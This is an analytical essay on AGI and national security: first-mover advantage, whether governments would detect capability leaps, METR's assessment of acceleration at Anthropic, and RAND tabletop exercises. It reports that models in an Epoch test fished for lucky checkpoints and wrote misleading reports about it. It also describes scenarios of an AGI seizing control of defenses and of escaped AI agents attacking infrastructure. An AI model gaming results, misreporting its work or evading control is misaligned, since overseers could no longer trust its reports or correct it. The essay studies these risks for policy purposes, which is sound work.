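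Fearon explains why adoption takes time. If AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, somebody would still have to build factories, settle thousands of design and production details, and train units to use the drones. People with conflicting interests would have to agree at each stage. AGI could speed up some of this work, but Fearon thinks that reorganizing large numbers of people is more a political problem than a technical one.

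A cyber weapon needs much less of this, because software costs almost nothing to copy and a small agency could use it without retraining an army. Horowitz's lesson therefore counts heavily against drone swarms as a sudden wonder weapon, but less against Mitre's example. Defending against a cyber weapon is slower, because thousands of organizations have to repair their own systems.

Even so, the programmers in Mitre's example would work for a company, and the Pentagon would have to be ready to work with it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, doubted in July 2025 that the Pentagon was ready. In an interview with ChinaTalk, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the department had too few senior people who understood AI and was too distant from AI companies. It also had no separate cyber service to compete with the Army, Navy and Air Force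 for money and promotions.

Danzig added that people first use a new technology to do their old jobs a little better. When the personal computer appeared, his law firm thought it would be great for word processing. One of the interviewers, Teddy Collins, had encountered the same attitude while helping to write the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI. Officials told him they understood that AI was a very big deal, and then said it might speed up a particular process by 30 percent.

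The Pentagon has since tried to move faster. Singh (2026) reports in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that in January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to design systems whose components they could replace at "commercial velocity". The order addresses the delay that worried Danzig, but commanders still have to find the experts and change how their units work.

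### Whether the lead would last

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI might take over AI research. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" expect progress to compound once AI systems do most of the research, and any gap between the leader and its rivals to keep growing. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough.

However, compounding does not by itself make a lead longer. Suppose two labs each double their capability every month, and one is three months behind. The leader's systems are always eight times as capable, and the absolute gap keeps growing, but the follower still reaches every level three months after the leader. If progress accelerates, the leader becomes more than eight times as capable, but with equal resources the delay is still three months. The leader can do more and more in those three months, but a short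 lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to do something the follower cannot undo.

Some supporters of the doctrine accept this and expect the leader to stop its rivals. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a country far enough ahead in superintelligent AI could interfere with its adversaries' AI programs while building an economic and then a military advantage. The closest historical precedent does not support this theory. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its monopoly to conquer its rivals or stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this to ethical and political restraint. However, one case is weak evidence, and a government that feared losing to a rival's AGI might be less restrained.

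Rivals would also respond. Weisiger cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides invested in jamming equipment and simple netting as drones became more important, and any system that gave one side an edge became a target for the other. Eberhardt Rechtin, the former ARPA director, expected a rival to have three to ten years to find a counter. If AI does the research, both the weapon and the counter could come much sooner. The surprised country is then worse off only if AI speeds up the weapon more than the counter.

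A company could end its country's lead by selling the product. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, partly because nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a powerful general-purpose system to the public. If the lab in Mitre's example sold the services of its million programmers, foreign governments could try to hire them too, perhaps through front companies.

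Danzig describes the first-mover advantage in cyber operations as "significant but perishable", which fits this evidence better than the dominance doctrine does. A country that moves first can repair its own software before anyone attacks it, and can plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. The repairs last longer, since a planted weapon works only until the opponent finds it. But Danzig does not think either would settle the contest, and he expects AI to be one more weapon in an endless struggle over software.

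### When solving one problem worsens another

In his June 2025 talk, Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could make others worse. Racing for a wonder weapon is the obvious way to avoid being second to it. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current competition "Manhattan Project 2".

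But if one country races for a decisive weapon, its rivals have reason to stop it before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this, which they call "mutually assured AI malfunction": any state that tried to dominate through AI could expect others to sabotage its projects. RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the theory. Whether or not the threat of sabotage works as a deterrent, attempts to solve the first problem could provoke the attacks that make up the fifth.

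These attacks would not require a real wonder weapon. Mitre told the senators that what countries believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. For example, fear of a German bomb drove many scientists on the original Manhattan Project, but Germany had considered a crash program and decided against it. Judging a rival's progress in AI may be even harder because, as Singh argues, nobody outside the labs can measure who is winning.

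Weisiger concludes that military AI will be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. This is limited reassurance, because companies seeking contracts and officials seeking budgets have reasons to exaggerate.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because countries cannot tell what their rivals have. She would shorten it by moving quickly and letting other governments see test results and how much computing is being used. But a government that believes in a decisive first-mover advantage will want to hide its progress, and Kreps acknowledges that a country that opened up alone could lose out. She also favors models that anyone can download. These would make progress more visible, but they would also give nonexperts powerful tools, which is Mitre and Predd's third problem.

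Moving quickly also creates risks. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, which raises the risk of losing control of AGI, the fourth problem. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, includes a fictional scenario that combines the first and fourth problems. An American AGI develops a defense against nuclear attack, persuades leaders that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart, and takes control of the country's defenses in 2030.

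None of this makes an attack on a leading AI program inevitable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, suggests that China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy what works. That strategy makes sense for a government that expects the leader's advantage to fade, but it would be reckless for one that believes a lead of a few months could be permanent.

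## Whether governments would see an AGI leap coming

A capability leap is a rise in what an AI system can do that is much larger or earlier than planners expected. AI has improved very quickly since 2025, but fast progress is not a leap if planners expected it. To recognize a leap, a government has to know both what people predicted and what AI can do now, and private companies hold much of the evidence about current abilities.

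### Benchmarks and forecasts

Scores on two difficult tests have risen steeply. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of two other recent models.

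A score can rise sharply even when the underlying ability improves steadily. If a model's odds of solving a Tier 4 problem grew by the same proportion every month, they would have to grow by about 60 percent a month to take the score from 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months. The score would rise by less than 3 points in the first month, about 12 in the seventh and less than 2 in the last. A planner who watched only the score would see a leap in the middle months, even though the odds were growing at the same rate throughout. But a planner in July 2025 could not have known that rate. If the odds had grown by 10 percent a month, the final score would have been about 17 percent.

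Recorded forecasts suggest that some experts underestimated how much AI research would speed up. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that many readers had thought extreme.

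If METR's central estimate is right, a planner who had expected 1.3 times the old pace would be about eight months behind after one year, measured in progress at the old pace. However, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, so Greenblatt may have been nearly right. As with the 1948 estimate of the Soviet bomb, the size of the surprise depends on which figure in the range one uses.

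### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's estimate relies on access that few outsiders get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time workers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

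The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

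*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning this limit. An official who read only such a summary would think the estimate firmer and broader than it is.

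METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could also redact any nonpublic information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, so outsiders cannot check why METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

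Anthropic has a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, since publication would help foreign labs as well as American ones, but that reason does not apply to a government that can handle secrets. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Full access would not settle the matter, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

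An earlier episode showed how much can depend on wording. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

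In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed. An early warning that comes months after it may have been due is less useful to a government, particularly if progress has doubled in speed.

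### What the public could see

Outsiders still had considerable evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. A similar document for a smaller model gave an estimate of about 1.7 times. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models showed the abilities relevant to AI research rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

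Mowshowitz accepts, however, that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden step, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In the terms historians use for Sputnik, public evidence gave strategic warning that AI could speed up AI research, but tactical warning of when this would happen required access to information inside the company. METR had that access because Anthropic agreed to it. The United States could compel an American company to provide such access, but for a Chinese lab it would have to rely on spies, published papers and whatever the lab released.

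Other evidence suggests that the most alarming kind of leap, in which AI takes over AI research entirely, has not yet begun. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

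GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after accounting for its method's considerable slowing of training. It also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their final write-ups barely mentioned or omitted the repeats, and made the methods seem more original than they were.

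By the time Epoch finished, newer models were available, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method from memory, and still fell short of the original. Epoch therefore learned that the newer models had trouble carrying out a known idea, but not whether they could have come up with it. A test built around a new discovery stops measuring invention once the discovery is in the models' training data, which is one reason abilities are getting harder to measure.

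This result is compatible with METR's. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster without being able to complete a project alone. Epoch's test used one invention and a few models, so it cannot show how close AI is to working alone. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. The misleading write-ups they found may be more troubling for a government, since people had to check every result by hand. Officials who used AI to help judge AI would face the same problem.

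### RAND's exercises

RAND has used role-play to study what officials would do with such evidence. Each of its "Day After AGI" exercises lasts two hours and usually has ten to sixteen players, who most often play the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they discuss what to recommend. The crisis then gets worse or changes direction, and they decide again. Notetakers record which judgments the decisions depended on and what the players wished the government had prepared.

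By October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the announcement that Jim Mitre described to the Senate. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its model has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario.

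The players immediately had to judge whether the technical claims about the Chinese timetable and the company's threshold were true. They also wanted the government to be able to quickly determine whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Players who expected such an advantage favored more aggressive action, which meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Many players recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI labs access to classified data.

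In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times, China fields an AI for cyber operations that is better than anything the United States has. This scenario is closer to Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, because the threat is a working capability rather than a program or a claim.

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States might have to mobilize to prevent a move against Taiwan. But if an AI had escaped control, they would need China's help to lock down networks, and they could not do both. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. In four runs, players called for faster ways to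 trace an attack, stronger infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players of Viral Uplift, a scenario about biological threats, likewise led RAND to propose better early warning and more intelligence work.

In exercises in Europe, the difficulty was getting information from a company that the government had supported. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging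 a national asset.

The officials had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, and the officials lost what leverage they had. They suggested requiring developers to share more information as a condition of public funding and purchases. That might work for a company that wants government money, but it would not affect the competitor.

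### What role-play can and cannot show

Girven describes the aim of these exercises as preparedness rather than prediction. They are good at showing which questions officials would need answered. The American and European players worked on different crises, but both wanted an independent way to check technical claims, so real officials probably would too.

The exercises are poor evidence about whether anyone would see a leap coming. Two Moonshots gives players an intelligence report on China's plan, so the hardest part of warning is already done. The exercises also cannot show how likely a scenario is, or whether an agency could carry out a decision that players reached in a few minutes.

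Not all the players were people who would make these decisions in a real crisis, either. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in a single run. Another run consisted mostly of junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a variety of backgrounds because so much about AGI is uncertain. That approach is sensible for collecting ideas but less so for predicting what a cabinet would do. The designers also chose to emphasize loss of control in this scenario. Some of the center's money comes from donors who have long supported work on the dangers of AI, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

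### Assessing, racing and riding out

The most direct remedy is for governments to become better at assessing AI. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommend that the American government expand its pool of AI experts and give them more access to the technology. Some official preparation has begun. In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts to discuss the warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, and steps worth taking in any case (FAS, 2026). The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, with a report to Congress due in January 2027.

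METR's work suggests how much a government evaluation team could achieve. Skilled evaluators with unusual access detected an acceleration that public models did not clearly show, but they could not say confidently whether the pace had risen by a third or tripled. They also needed eleven weeks, in which a lab moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in about five months. A permanent government team could work faster than one that starts from nothing and could compare several companies, but it would still know much less about labs abroad.

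Racing is attractive to people who doubt they would get reliable warning of a rival's AGI, since a country that gets AGI first cannot be surprised by a rival getting there first. Racing does not protect the country from being surprised by its own AI, and it makes sense mainly if the first-mover advantage lasts, which the players in Two Moonshots could not determine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a mathematical game between countries. When the model includes risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse or loss of control, the countries cooperate under some conditions. The winner would also face those risks, so winning is worth less.

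Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Unlike resilience, restraint has the same weakness as warning, because each country must be able to see whether the other is complying.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a strategy around the possibility of surprise. They draw inspiration from developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country whose nuclear forces could ride out an attack and still retaliate did not have to launch them at the first alarm, and its rival had less to gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military AI. They want the United States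 to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

The strategy's main advantage is that it requires less foresight. A government that can absorb a first blow does not need to know exactly which weapon is coming or when, and it can wait for better evidence before acting on a claim like the one in Two Moonshots. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes a similar case for being ready to adapt plans, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive strategy, so even a government that wants to race should fund it.

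Rideout would fail against a weapon that left nothing able to recover. The objections to splendid first strikes make such a weapon unlikely but do not rule it out, and a country that prepared only to recover might notice the danger too late. A government therefore still needs some ability to assess AI, if only to know which systems to protect first. It also has to prepare before the crisis. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought that current defenses would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once uncontrolled AI agents had spread through the world's networks.
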